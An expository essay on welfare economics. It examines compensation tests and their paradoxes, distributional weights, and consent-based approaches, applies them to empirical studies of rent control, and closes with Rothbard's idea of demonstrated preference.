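In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal could both pass the test. His argument is easiest to follow if we say that a change passes whenever the goods in the new state could be shared out to make a Pareto improvement on the old one.

Suppose A and B consume only bread and wine, and (2,0) means two loaves and no bottles. In state X, A has (2,0) and B has (0,1). In state Y, A has (1,0) and B has (0,2). A ranks (1,1) above (2,0) and (2,0) above (1,0), while B ranks (1,1) above (0,2) and (0,2) above (0,1).

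| State | A has | B has |
|---|---|---|
| X | (2,0) | (0,1) |
| Y | (1,0) | (0,2) |
| Y, after B gives A a bottle | (1,1) | (0,1) |
| X, after A gives B a loaf | (1,0) | (1,1) |

Moving from X to Y helps B and hurts A. But in Y, B could give A a bottle. A would then have (1,1), which he prefers to what he had in X, and B would have (0,1), exactly what he had in X. The move therefore passes. (If bread and wine came in small enough amounts, A could hand back a little of the wine and both would be ahead.)

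Moving from Y to X helps A and hurts B. In X, A could give B a loaf. B would then have (1,1), which he prefers to what he had in Y, and A would have (1,0), the same as in Y. So this move passes the compensation test too. If passing the test meant that society was better off, X and Y would each be better than the other.

Scitovsky called this an "absurd result" and proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails. Under this rule, neither X nor Y is better than the other. But in 1950 Paul Samuelson showed that this rule does not fully solve the problem. Let Z be the third row of the table, where A has (1,1) and B has (0,1). Moving from X to Z is a Pareto improvement, so it passes. Suppose also that B prefers a bottle to a loaf. Then the reverse move fails, because no way of sharing out X's two loaves and one bottle in whole units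 would leave both people at least as well off as in Z. Under Scitovsky's rule, Z is therefore better than X but Y is not, even though Y and Z contain the same goods.

Samuelson concluded that one should compare every possible distribution of the goods in each state. One state's goods would be better only if, for every way of sharing out the other state's goods, its own goods could be shared out in a way that everyone preferred. This prevents contradictions but leaves many more states unranked.

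Under the original figures, repealing rent control does not have this problem. The three people's valuations of the flat stay the same when money changes hands, so repeal passes the test and its reversal fails. The contradiction between X and Y arises because a bottle is worth more to somebody who already has a loaf.

### When the money total is misleading

Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that even when gains and losses measured in money add up to a positive total, the gainers may not be able to compensate the losers.

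Suppose C and D share 100 loaves and 100 bottles. C always spends three-quarters of her income on bread and the rest on wine, and D does the opposite. C has $468 and D has $132. Bread costs $3.84 a loaf and wine $2.16 a bottle, because at those prices they buy exactly what there is. The government then swaps their incomes. D, who prefers wine, now has most of the money, so the prices swap as well, with bread at $2.16 and wine at $3.84.

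C has lost income, but the bread she likes has become cheaper. The cost of keeping her as well off as before changes by a factor of

(2.16/3.84)^(3/4) × (3.84/2.16)^(1/4) = 3/4.

She would therefore need $351 instead of $468. Since she has $132, her loss is $219. D's favourite good has become more expensive, so he would need 4/3 of his old income, or $176, to be as well off as before. Since he has $468, his gain is $292. The net gain is $292 − $219 = $73.

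Despite the total of +$73, D could not compensate C and have $73 left. The amounts of bread and wine are the same as before, and the original arrangement was Pareto efficient, so D cannot be better off once C has been fully compensated. If D gave C $219, she would spend most of it on bread, the price of bread would rise, and $219 would no longer be enough to compensate her. Swapping the incomes back would also produce a total of +$73.

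According to the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Blackorby and Donaldson later found that this is normal. For a move between two efficient states, the total is never negative, and it is generally positive if relative prices change and people substitute one good for another. The total is reliable if relative prices stay fixed. A dispute over one flat will hardly affect other prices, so this objection does not apply to the $600. Lifting rent control across a city would change rents for many people, so a positive total would be weaker evidence that the winners could compensate the losers.

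One solution is to measure resources instead of money. Baqaee and Burstein (2025), in *Aggregate Efficiency with Heterogeneous Agents*, ask how far the whole set of feasible consumption plans could shrink before it became impossible to keep everyone at least as well off as they are now. If C is the set of feasible plans and c⁰ is what people have now, their measure is

A(c⁰, C) = the largest φ for which some plan in C, divided by φ, leaves everyone at least as well off as c⁰.

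If A is 1.01, the economy could throw away about 1% of every good and still compensate everyone. In the bread and wine example A is exactly 1, so the income swap produces no gain. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, had made the related suggestion of calculating whether compensation is possible in an imaginary economy with reduced output.

Baqaee and Burstein use only each person's own ranking, so they avoid both Boadway's problem and interpersonal comparisons. They also don't say who should get any resources left over. However, their measure depends on the starting point, and the ranking of two policies can reverse from a different one. For small changes, it gives approximately the same result as the money total if compensation itself costs nothing.

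### Whether equal dollars are a comparison

Even when the winners could certainly compensate the losers, it is unclear what follows if they don't. Replying to two Austrian critics in *Probability, Common Sense, and Realism*, Caplan (2001) defends the test by pointing out that it compares willingness to pay, not utilities. He is right about the arithmetic, since $800 is more than $200 however anyone feels about money. Caplan considers the standard coherent but says he would reject it as an absolute ethic.

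Arithmetic alone is not enough to conclude that repeal makes society better off. If the landlord pays Ana $300, repeal with the payment is a Pareto improvement, and the compensation test adds nothing. If he keeps the money, Ana is $200 a month worse off, and the fact that he could have paid her doesn't help her. Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued that the test is redundant when the winners pay and unconvincing when they don't.

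Calling repeal an improvement when Ana is not compensated requires judging that the $800 gain matters more than her $200 loss. Anyone who adds the figures makes that judgment by counting every dollar equally. Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, notes that the ordinary test is mathematically equivalent to adding up everyone's gains and losses with a weight of 1 for each person. Hicks had objected to Pigou's method because equal weights are only one choice among many, and the same objection applies to Hicks's own test when the losers are not compensated.

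The Oxford economist I. M. D. Little drew a similar conclusion in *A Critique of Welfare Economics* (1950). He wanted economists to ask whether the losers could profitably bribe the gainers to give up a change, and whether the change would redistribute wealth in a good way. Ana couldn't stop the repeal with a bribe, because she would offer at most $200 and the others would want $800. Little thought that deciding whether it is good to move money from Ana to the landlord required a value judgement.

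A defender of the test might reply that a government makes thousands of decisions, and that somebody who loses from one will gain from others. If every decision passes the test, most people may gain more than they lose in the long run. This is a better argument than saying that Ana could have received compensation, but it depends on the losses falling on different people. If tenants like Ana lose from one decision after another, the gains will keep going to other people.

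### Weighting the gains and losses

Once equal weights are recognised as a choice, one can try others. Let Ana's dollar count w times as much as a dollar to the landlord or Ben. The weighted total for repeal is

700 + 100 − 200w,

which is positive if w is less than 4 and negative if w is more than 4. Control is therefore better than repeal if Ana's dollar counts more than four times as much as the others'. The buyout is better than the ceiling whatever the weights, as long as they are positive, because all three people gain from it.

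People might try to derive w from income. If everyone's satisfaction is the logarithm of their income, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to Ana as to the landlord or Ben when each of them has four times her income. If satisfaction is the square root of income, they would need sixteen times her income for the same ratio. How people deal with risk might provide some evidence about which formula fits them better, but putting Ana and the landlord on one scale is still an interpersonal comparison, as it was with Pigou's rich man and poor man.

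Rothbard objected to assumptions of this kind in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*. He argued that "equal" in Robbins's assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction has no meaning without a unit of satisfaction, so even an ethical assumption cannot make the comparison possible. This is a serious difficulty for Robbins's wording, but weights can avoid it by referring to dollars. Setting w at 4 expresses the ethical judgement that one would be equally content to see Ana get $1 or the landlord get $4, which has a definite meaning without a unit of satisfaction.

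Rothbard's other objection is harder to answer. He imagined two policies that each benefit 99% of people and harm 1%. One enslaves the 1%, and the other takes away their government subsidy. Even if the gains and losses in utility were about the same under both, he expected people to judge the two policies very differently. No set of weights on people's gains and losses can explain this, because the difference lies in what the policies do to the 1%.

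The weights also don't have to be exact. In 1970 Sen proposed "partial comparability", in which people may be able to compare gains and losses roughly, if not precisely. One of his examples was the emperor Nero, said to have burned Rome. It seems possible to say that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing exactly how to convert his satisfaction into theirs.

Sen's method ranks one state above another only if it is better under every conversion rate that seems reasonable. He applied this to units of utility, but it also works for dollars. If reasonable people think Ana's dollar should count between one and three times as much as the others', repeal is better than control, since the weighted total is between $200 and $600. If they think it should count between five and eight times as much, control is better. If the range is from two to six, the method does not rank the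 two states.

The narrower the range of weights, the more states one can rank. A single set of weights ranks everything, while allowing all positive weights brings back the Pareto criterion in this example, because some favour control and others favour repeal. Sen's approach therefore lets one reject Robbins's demand for an exact, provable comparison without claiming to know precisely how much Ana's loss matters. It doesn't settle which weights are reasonable. Insisting that only the landlord's interests matter is not a logical mistake, and most people would exclude that view because they find it unfair.

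### Compensation through taxes

Hendren proposes weights for a different purpose. He starts from Hicks's warning that paying compensation is likely to affect production, and that economists should count any resulting loss. Governments mostly redistribute money through taxes and benefits, which change how much people earn. Hendren therefore asks how much it costs the government to make people at each income level $1 better off.

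If nobody changed their behaviour, the cost would always be $1. Using US tax returns from 2012 and existing estimates of how people respond to taxes, he finds that the cost is about $1.15 for people with low incomes, because some adjust their earnings to get more of a tax credit. For people with high incomes it is about $0.65, because lower tax rates encourage them to earn more, and the government taxes the extra earnings. Giving up $1 of benefit to the poor could therefore pay for about 1.15/0.65 = $1.77 of benefit to the rich.

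Suppose Ana has a low income and the landlord and Ben have high ones. Taxing away the $800 that the two men gain from repeal would raise about 800 × 0.65 = $520. Compensating Ana for her $200 loss would cost about 200 × 1.15 = $230. That leaves $290, so repeal still passes. Someone who thinks Ana's dollar should count five times as much as the landlord's could accept this conclusion, provided the government actually changes the taxes. If it doesn't, they should prefer control.

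Economists call Hendren's figures inverse-optimum weights because a government that weighted each person's dollar by them would find the existing tax system optimal. The weights may reflect the country's own judgement about rich and poor, but they may also reflect lobbying or mistakes in setting taxes. They also vary between countries, and Hendren cites estimates for France that are close to zero for the highest incomes.

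The weights can greatly change comparisons that cover a whole country. Average US household income rose by about $18,300 between 1979 and 2012. Hendren calculates that the rise would have been about $15,000 if the government had used taxes to share the growth equally, because redistribution would have used up part of it.

Rent control shows a limit of his method. An income tax can treat Ana differently from the landlord, but not from other people with her income. If ten people have her income and she is the only one losing a cheap flat, paying all ten $200 would cost about $2,300. A tax on everyone with the landlord's income would also fall on people who gained nothing from repeal. Hendren accepts that when people with the same income gain or lose different amounts, the test must use the smallest gain or largest loss at each income level to ensure that everyone is better off. Repeal would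 then fail the test, even though the landlord could easily compensate Ana directly.

Taxes can also create new losers by changing wages. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, study how to design an income tax reform that makes up for people's losses from an economic disruption, and apply their results to the spread of robots. An earlier version with the same title starts with the case where taxes do not affect wages. The government could then adjust each person's average tax rate to cancel out the change in their wage. But when a tax change leads people to work more or less, wages move again, and the reform must make up for that as well. Once everyone is as well off as before the disruption, whatever the reform adds to the government's budget is the gain from the disruption.

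The cost of compensation can determine whether there is a gain. Baqaee and Burstein apply their measure to the effect of China's economic rise on the United States. They find a gain if American workers can move between sectors or if the government can compensate losers at no cost, but a loss if workers have to stay in narrow industries and redistribution is difficult or impossible. Counting only the compensation that a government could carry out avoids assuming unrealistic transfers, but people who lose from a policy still have no protection unless the government actually pays them.

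### Actual payment and consent

Rothbard thought potential compensation was irrelevant. He argued that economists who want to compare real states of affairs must look at who actually wins and loses. In his view, only compensation that leaves nobody worse off could justify saying that social utility had risen.

Rothbard also doubted that anyone could know whether a payment was large enough. Suppose the government repeals rent control and sends Ana a cheque for $250. Because the cheque is a gift, accepting it doesn't show that she would rather have $250 than the flat. Asking her wouldn't help, he wrote, because people who expect compensation have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Someone might even claim that no amount could make up for the change, and one such person would defeat the scheme.

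These are good objections to compensation that a government sets by itself, but they are weaker when Ana can refuse the payment. If the landlord offers her $250 to give up her tenancy and she agrees, she has chosen the money over the flat. The payment is then part of an exchange, and nobody else has to estimate her loss.

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had proposed a political version of this idea in 1896. He wanted parliaments to vote on each new public expense together with the taxes that would pay for it. If a project was worth more than it cost, some division of the taxes should leave everybody better off, and members could keep proposing divisions until one won general support. If none did, the project was probably not worth the money. For the flood wall, any division of the taxes that left all three neighbours better off should pass unanimously.

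Wicksell recognised that requiring complete unanimity would let one person block a good project to get a better deal, so he was willing to accept approximate unanimity. This makes agreement easier to reach, but the majority can then impose a loss on the few who vote no. One would again have to decide whether their loss matters less than everyone else's gain.

In 1959 the American economist James Buchanan used Wicksell's approach to define what economists should do. He argued that because an economist cannot see people's preferences directly, her claim that a reform would benefit everyone is only a hypothesis. She should propose the reform together with the payments needed to compensate the losers, and people test the hypothesis by accepting or rejecting the package. Buchanan required compensation because the losers' agreement was the evidence that the change was an improvement, not because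 they deserved it.

This avoids interpersonal comparisons better than the compensation test does, because Ana judges for herself whether $250 is enough and nobody weighs her loss against the landlord's gain. A refusal is harder to interpret, because Ana might find the money too little or might be holding out for a better offer, as she did when the buyout failed.

Consent also depends on what people are entitled to before the bargaining begins. Wicksell acknowledged that his method could produce just taxes only if the existing distribution of property was just. If rent control is already in force, the landlord and Ben need Ana's agreement to end it, and she can insist on at least $200 a month. If it isn't, Ana needs their agreement to introduce it, and she can't afford the $800 they would want. Ben ends up with the flat in both cases if the bargaining succeeds, but Ana gets paid only if rent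 control was already in force.

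## What studies of rent control show about efficiency

In the housing example, we know what the flat is worth to everyone. Economists who study actual rent control have to work from rents, addresses and sale prices, and much of what they measure doesn't bear directly on efficiency. If rent control only moves money from landlords to tenants, then neither the outcome with it nor the outcome without it is Pareto superior to the other. It is harder to find evidence of inefficiency, which would have to show that people are missing deals they would all welcome.

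*Rent Control* (Kholodilin 2024) sorts about 200 studies by the direction of the effect they found. It is a summary written for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London.

| Effect of rent control on | Fall | No effect | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents of controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Rents of uncontrolled homes | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Supply of housing | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
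| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| How often people move | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Misallocation of homes | 0 | 0 | 14 |

The pattern is fairly consistent, but counting studies this way gives a strict rent freeze in one decade the same weight as a loose cap in another, and it doesn't show how large the effects are. *A visual essay in housing economics* reports that, on average, published studies find that rent control lowers controlled rents by 9.4% and raises uncontrolled rents by 4.8%.

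Kholodilin acknowledges that his review gives a far from complete picture of rent control's net effects. He wants governments to do a full cost-benefit analysis before they introduce rent control, and he leaves the question of whether lower inequality is good to politics. But analysts who count every dollar equally have already taken a position on that question, because they give no value to lower inequality in itself.

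### Flats that go to people who would pay less for them

In *The Misallocation of Housing Under Rent Control*, Glaeser and Luttmer (2003) looked for mismatches between people and apartments in New York. They compared how much housing different demographic groups had there with how much the same groups had in places without rent control. Suppose families with children have twice as many rooms as single people in cities without rent control, but only one and a half times as many in New York. Then some single New Yorkers are probably keeping large apartments that families would pay more for. Glaeser and Luttmer concluded that a significant fraction of the city's apartments were misallocated in this way. In a 1997 working paper, they put the cost at $200 per apartment a year.

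That is less than $17 a month, compared with $600 in the housing example. The method cannot detect mismatches within a group, so it would miss Ana and Ben's mismatch if they were both single and the same age. It also assumes that without rent control New Yorkers would divide their housing much as people do elsewhere. The estimate is for New York in the 1990s or earlier.

*The Social Costs of Rent Control Revisited* (Glaeser 1996) explains why a mild ceiling can do more harm through mismatches than through shortages. Suppose 2,000 would-be tenants value a flat at $1, $2 and so on up to $2,000 a month, and landlords' minimum rents are spread out in the same way. The market rent is then about $1,000, and about 1,000 people rent flats.

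A ceiling of $990 removes ten flats from the market. The surplus lost on them is about ½ × 10 × $20 = $100 a month. But 1,010 people now want the remaining 990 flats. If a lottery decides who gets them, the average tenant values a flat at $1,495, compared with $1,505 if the flats went to the people who would pay most. This mismatch costs 990 × $10 = $9,900 a month. With a ceiling of $900, the loss from the removed flats is $10,000, a hundred times as large, while the loss from the mismatch is $90,000, about nine times as large.

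Assuming that flats are allocated by lottery probably overstates the mismatch between tenants and flats at first, because sitting tenants chose their flats at market rents. Mismatches then build up as people's lives change. Kholodilin gives the example of an elderly widow who stays in a large controlled flat after her family has moved out, while bigger households search for housing.

Economists also use "misallocation" to mean quite different things. *Housing Inequality* studies Hong Kong, where nearly a third of residents live in rent-regulated public housing. It reports that misallocation grew between 2006 and 2016 because more of that housing went to people with higher incomes. In *Housing Market Spillovers*, Autor, Palmer and Pathak (2014) use a model of Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which rent control misallocates homes by letting people with lower incomes live in them. Neither pattern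 alone shows that everyone could gain from a change. Replacing a richer tenant with a poorer one, or the reverse, makes somebody worse off unless the new tenant pays the old one to leave.

In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian note that San Francisco landlords may legally pay tenants to leave, and that such payments are common and can be large. Landlords there can charge a new tenant the market rent, so they can gain when a tenant leaves.

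A landlord's payment to a tenant to leave is better evidence of a mutual gain than a comparison of demographic groups, because both have agreed to the deal. The evidence is weaker if the tenant fears eviction. San Francisco landlords can evict tenants in order to move in themselves or to take the building off the rental market, so some tenants may accept the money only because they expect to lose the flat anyway. In Cambridge, the rent stayed capped when a tenant left, so landlords had much less reason to pay anyone to go.

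### Money that moves from one group to another

From 1970 to 1994, Cambridge controlled rents for rental homes built before 1969, which were about a third of the city's homes. In November 1994, Massachusetts voters abolished rent control by 51% to 49%, although nearly 60% of Cambridge voters wanted to keep it. Most controls ended two months later.

Autor and colleagues compared the assessed values of houses and condominiums in 1994 and 2004. They looked at whether formerly controlled homes gained more value than never-controlled homes, and whether homes gained more when a larger share of the homes within 0.2 miles had been controlled. They estimate that ending rent control added about $2.0 billion in 2008 dollars, a quarter of the total rise in value.

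| Source of the rise in value | Amount |
|---|---|
| Formerly controlled homes: end of their own controls | $310 million |
| Formerly controlled homes: changes in the neighbourhood | $539 million |
| Never-controlled homes: changes in the neighbourhood | $1,128 million |

Much of the $310 million is a transfer from tenants to owners through higher rents. A survey for the city found that median rents rose by 40% between 1994 and 1997 for people who had lived in controlled homes, compared with 13% for sitting tenants in other homes. Calling the transfer a gain or a loss for society would require weighing the owners' money against the tenants'.

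The other $1.7 billion is more relevant to efficiency. Owners of never-controlled homes could already charge market rents, so if their homes became more valuable, people must have been willing to pay more to live there. New investment accounts for at most 12% of the $2.0 billion. Autor and colleagues infer that most of the rest came from changes in local amenities and in who lived in Cambridge, though they could not examine this thoroughly.

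Autor and colleagues' model assumes that people like having richer neighbours. But if a rich household moves to Cambridge from the next town, Cambridge gains a rich neighbour and the next town loses one, so higher prices in Cambridge may overstate the overall gain. Tenants of never-controlled flats who did not care about the changes would also have been worse off if their rent went up. Autor and colleagues conclude that the efficiency cost of rent control was large relative to the transfer, but they left apartment buildings out of the calculation, and including them could have changed both figures.

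In a 2012 version of the paper, Autor and colleagues observe that the Cambridge vote implies that the median voter thought the benefits of rent control exceeded its costs. A majority vote does not show that a policy is efficient. But if people voted for the outcome that was better for them, nearly 60% ranked control above repeal and the rest ranked repeal above control, so the two outcomes were Pareto-unranked.

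By contrast, voters in St Paul, Minnesota, introduced rent control in November 2021. The law capped rent increases at 3% a year, even when a new tenant moved in, and covered new buildings as well as old ones (Asquith 2021, *Rent control comes to the Midwest*).

*The Redistribution of Housing Wealth Caused by Rent Control* (Ahern and Giacoletti, 2024) uses nearly 170,000 property sales to compare St Paul with the areas around it. Property values in the city fell by 4.4% to 5.8% in the nine months after the rent control vote. Apartment buildings with at least eight units lost more than 13% of their value. *Evaluating Effects of Rent Controls on Multifamily Property Values* (Qassim, 2026), a student thesis with sales data up to 2025, estimates a fall of about 20% to 30% for large apartment buildings, though with only moderate statistical significance.

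If a building loses $100,000 in value because its tenants will pay $100,000 less in rent, the fall in price is a pure transfer. If the owner also stops repairing the roof, some of the loss benefits nobody. Sale prices alone don't show how much of a loss is a transfer. Ahern and Giacoletti estimate tenants' gains by assuming that they equal landlords' losses, so they do not measure those gains independently.

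On that assumption, tenants with incomes below $22,500 gained $2,667 on average, and tenants with incomes above $90,000 gained $15,563. Ahern and Giacoletti call this regressive. Someone who thinks a dollar matters more than about six times as much to the poorer tenant would value the poorer tenant's gain more.

People who owned and lived in their homes bore the largest share of the total loss. Ahern and Giacoletti use a model to attribute about two-thirds of the fall in those homes' value to indirect effects, such as worse neighbourhoods. That part of the fall may be an efficiency loss, but it reflects what buyers expected in the first nine months, before most of the effects could have happened.

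### Supply, upkeep and moving house

San Francisco introduced rent control in 1979 but exempted small buildings with an owner living in them. A 1994 ballot measure ended the exemption for those built before 1980. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compares people who were renting in the newly controlled buildings with people renting in similar small buildings built in the 1980s, which stayed exempt.

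Landlords responded by leaving the rental market. Newly controlled buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership, and the number of renters living in them fell by 15 percentage points from 1994 levels. The people who moved into the converted and rebuilt housing had incomes at least 18% higher than those of people in comparison buildings in the same postcode. Diamond and colleagues conclude that rent control contributed to the gentrification it was supposed to prevent.

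A rented flat that becomes a condominium still houses somebody, so the supply of rental housing falls by more than the total supply of housing. An analyst who applies the compensation test to the conversion has to compare what the flat was worth to a tenant with what it is worth to its new owner.

These results seem to conflict with those from Cambridge, where investment rose after rent control ended. Diamond and colleagues explain that studies of repeal cover only buildings that stayed under control until the end, while many San Francisco landlords had escaped control by converting or rebuilding. Cambridge had restricted conversions since 1979. The effect of a rent ceiling on upkeep therefore depends partly on whether landlords can escape it in these ways.

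Looser controls may have smaller effects. California's statewide law limits annual rent increases to 5% plus inflation, up to 10%. Gabriel and Sayantani (2026), in *Third Generation Rent Control*, found that the law caused no detectable loss of rental homes through conversion in San Diego. A cap that high may rarely limit rent increases, in which case it would also do little for tenants. The San Diego finding is therefore a poor guide to the effects of a freeze, such as the one Zohran Mamdani promised when he ran for mayor of New York. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *All Things in Moderation, Including Rent Control?*, the proposed freeze would cover about 40% of the city's housing.

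Rent control also makes people move less. Five to ten years after the San Francisco vote, 18% of the comparison group were still at their 1994 address, and the figure was 3.5 percentage points higher for newly controlled tenants. Kholodilin lists reduced mobility among the harmful effects of rent control, while Diamond and colleagues treat staying as evidence that tenants value the protection. A tenant who stays near her friends and her children's school may be much better off. Her staying suggests inefficiency only if she would move in exchange for part of her rent saving in cash, and someone would pay her that much.

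Diamond and her colleagues used a model of how people choose neighbourhoods to try to add up the effects on tenants. In the Cato brief, they estimate that rent control was worth $2.9 billion to the tenants it covered. But the smaller supply of rental housing raised rents across the city by 5.1%, which cost tenants another $2.9 billion. People already living in San Francisco paid 58% of that cost, or about $1.7 billion, so as a group they had a net gain of about $1.2 billion. Future residents paid the rest, about $1.2 billion.

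The two totals cancel out only if a dollar matters equally to both groups. They also leave out landlords. Those with controlled flats lost rent, while those with uncontrolled flats collected the higher rents that other tenants paid. The totals therefore don't show whether the policy passed the compensation test.

### Landlords with market power

In his 1995 article *Time for Revisionism on Rent Control?*, the economist Richard Arnott argued that economists' hostility to rent control came largely from the strict controls of the 1940s. Later laws often allowed regular increases or exempted new buildings. He also argued that landlords have some market power, because flats differ and searching for one takes time. If so, a well-designed rent ceiling might improve on the free market.

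Suppose the landlord in the housing example has two identical flats and must charge the same rent for both. If he charges $1,500, only Ben rents, and the landlord's surplus is $900. To attract Ana as well, he would have to lower the rent to $1,000, which would reduce his surplus to 2 × $400 = $800. He therefore leaves one flat empty. With a rent ceiling of $800, he lets both flats and his surplus is $400.

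| Monthly surplus with two flats | Landlord | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control: Ben rents at $1,500 and one flat is empty | $900 | $0 | $100 |
| Ceiling of $800: both rent | $400 | $200 | $800 |

The ceiling passes the compensation test because Ana and Ben gain $900 together and the landlord loses $500, but neither state is Pareto-superior to the other. The state without rent control is inefficient, since the landlord could let the empty flat to Ana for $800 while Ben kept paying $1,500. The landlord and Ana would each gain $200 and Ben would lose nothing, so, as with the buyout, identifying the inefficiency requires no weights.

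If rent control mainly worked by countering landlords' market power, it would often increase the supply of housing. It did so in only one of the 16 studies of supply that Kholodilin counted. This is evidence that countering market power was not the main effect of the laws in those studies, but it is not evidence against Arnott's claim about a well-designed ceiling. In the example of the two flats, a ceiling below the landlord's minimum of $600 would leave both empty.

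Landlords don't always charge as much as they can. *Landlord size, rent controls, and rent pricing behaviour* (2026) covers more than 334,000 tenancy registrations in Ireland from 2022 to 2024 and reports that 60% of rents did not change from one year to the next, even though market rents were rising.

### Insurance against rent increases

Diamond and colleagues also describe how rent control insures tenants against rises in local rents, a benefit that a simple supply and demand diagram leaves out. Most tenants cannot buy such insurance. If rents rise, someone with no ties to an area can move somewhere cheaper, but moving is harder for a tenant whose job, friends and children's school are nearby.

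Suppose next year's rent for Ben's flat is equally likely to be $1,100 or $1,500, an average of $1,300. Ben dislikes the risk and would rather agree now to pay $1,340 than take it. The landlord would accept any fixed rent above $1,300. A fixed rent of $1,325 would therefore make both better off, judging by what they know today. If something prevents them from agreeing on it, such as the cost of writing and enforcing a long lease, a government might help.

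The case for the lease doesn't require weighing one person's gain against another's loss, but the case for a rent ceiling does, because a ceiling protects Ben without paying the landlord to take on the risk. Diamond and colleagues suggest that the government could itself insure tenants against large rent increases, which might avoid the fall in supply. Taxpayers would bear the cost, so this would not be a Pareto improvement either unless they gained something in return.

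In 2023, Jack Favilukis, Pierre Mabille and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh published a model of the New York housing market that included insurance. According to Gothamist's *Study Says Rent Control Is Good For Cities, Debunking Conventional Economists' Wisdom*, expanding rent control in the model raised the city's total welfare. People had less reason to fear losing their home if they lost their job, and this outweighed the harm from a smaller housing supply. The results also suggested that more narrowly targeted rent control would work better.

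Van Nieuwerburgh explained that a welfare gain of 1% means a household would give up 1% of its consumption every year to have the new policy. This measure uses only the household's own preferences, but a total for the city has to combine the gains of some households with the losses of others. Averaging the percentages, for example, would give a dollar for a household that spends $20,000 a year ten times the weight of a dollar for one that spends $200,000.

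*Rent Control?* (Rotberg and Zhang, 2026) compares people's welfare more explicitly. In its model, common types of rent control raise long-run welfare when the government cannot redistribute money well enough through taxes and benefits. The gain comes from moving money from landlords to poor tenants, which Rotberg and Zhang judge to outweigh the damage to the housing market. Someone who valued every dollar equally, regardless of who had it, would not count that transfer as a gain.

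### From a measured effect to the word "inefficient"

Each effect that economists measure needs further assumptions before it supports the conclusion that a rent-controlled market is Pareto inefficient.

| Measured effect | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Some tenants value their flats less than other people do | Somebody would pay enough to satisfy both the tenant and the landlord, after the costs of making the deal |
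| Controlled rents and property values fall | Part of the owners' loss benefits nobody, and a feasible change could recover it |
| Landlords let fewer flats | A would-be tenant and a landlord could agree on a rent, and their deal would leave the flat's present occupant no worse off |
| Landlords do fewer repairs | The tenant would pay more for the repairs than they cost, but the law or the cost of bargaining prevents a deal |
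| Tenants move less | Some would leave for a payment that somebody else would be willing to make |
| Nearby homes lose value | The loss is not offset by gains elsewhere, and a feasible change could reverse it while compensating everyone it harmed |

To apply the compensation test, an analyst would also need to put a money value on the gains and losses of people who move away or never manage to move in.

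Cities could check some of these assumptions by letting landlords and sitting tenants agree to waive the ceiling. If tenants could safely refuse, each deal would be evidence that the ceiling had prevented a mutual gain. A lack of deals would be harder to interpret, because people might be satisfied with their flats, unable to agree on a price, or unaware that they could make an offer.

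## Rothbard's rule that only action reveals preference

If the law let Ana and the landlord waive the rent ceiling and they did so, their choice would show that both of them wanted to. Rothbard thought economists should never guess at people's preferences and should use only those that people show through an actual choice, at the time they make it. He called this principle demonstrated preference and built his 1956 essay, *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, around it.

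### What a choice shows

In Rothbard's examples, someone who spends an hour at a concert instead of a film shows that he ranked the concert higher, and someone who pays $5 for a shirt shows that he preferred it to anything else he could have done with the money. From each choice, an observer learns how one person ranked what he chose against what he gave up.

A choice reveals less about a person's preferences than it may seem. Fegley and Israel (2024), in *A defense of Austrian welfare economics*, imagine that Murray offers Paul an apple or a pear and Paul takes the pear. Paul may like pears better, or he may want Murray to think so. We know for certain only that he expected to be better off taking the pear than taking the apple, and he may still regret it once he tastes it.

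The choice also doesn't show that Paul is better off than he was before Murray turned up. Murray's stare may have frightened him. Fegley and Israel quote an example from the economist Jeffrey Herbener, in which a man at dinner dislikes the turn the conversation has taken but stays until the party breaks up. An observer can conclude that he preferred staying to leaving, but not that he went home happier than he came. Demonstrated preference only compares what a person chose with what he gave up at the same moment, so it can't show whether he is better off at one moment than at another.

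Without rent control, Ben rents the flat for $1,500. His choice shows that he would rather have the flat than the $1,500, and the landlord's shows the reverse. Neither choice shows that Ben would have paid $1,600 or that the landlord would have accepted $600, so we know that both surpluses are above zero, but not that they are $100 and $900. Now suppose the landlord raises the rent to $1,550 and Ben stays. By the original figures he has lost $50 a month, but under Rothbard's rule an economist can't conclude this, because the conclusion depends on comparing this month with last month.

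Rothbard thought money could sometimes provide a finer ranking. Robbins had remarked that he preferred a Rembrandt to a Holbein far less than he preferred a Holbein to a Munnings, which seemed to imply that he could measure his own utility. Rothbard replied that if someone would pay up to $10,000 for the Rembrandt, $8,000 for the Holbein and $20 for the Munnings, one can rank the paintings and the sums of money together without measuring anything. But buying the Rembrandt for $9,000 would show only that the buyer ranks it above $9,000. Finding the $10,000 maximum would take a series of offers at different prices, and either the buyer would face them at different times or most of them would be hypothetical.

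The economist Alan Sweezy made the more basic objection that if we learn about desires only from actions, "each individual acts as he desires" means no more than "each individual acts as he acts". Rothbard answered that people, unlike stones and planets, act for a purpose. A desire leads a person to act, and others can infer the desire from the action. He was following the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who used the name praxeology for the study of what follows from the fact that people act. This is a reasonable answer to Sweezy, but it treats desires as more than behaviour, and Bryan Caplan later used that against Rothbard.

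### Changing tastes and Samuelson's method

Paul Samuelson's theory of revealed preference also starts from choices, but it combines many choices by the same person to work out a single ranking. This works only if the ranking stays the same.

Suppose apples cost $1 and pears $2 in the first week, and a shopper spends $12 on four of each. She could have bought eight apples and two pears for the same money, so she reveals that she prefers four of each. In the second week both fruits cost $1, and she spends $10 on eight apples and two pears, although four of each would have cost $8. Under Samuelson's theory the two purchases conflict, because no single ranking accounts for both. Rothbard would conclude only that she preferred one bundle in the first week and the other in the second.

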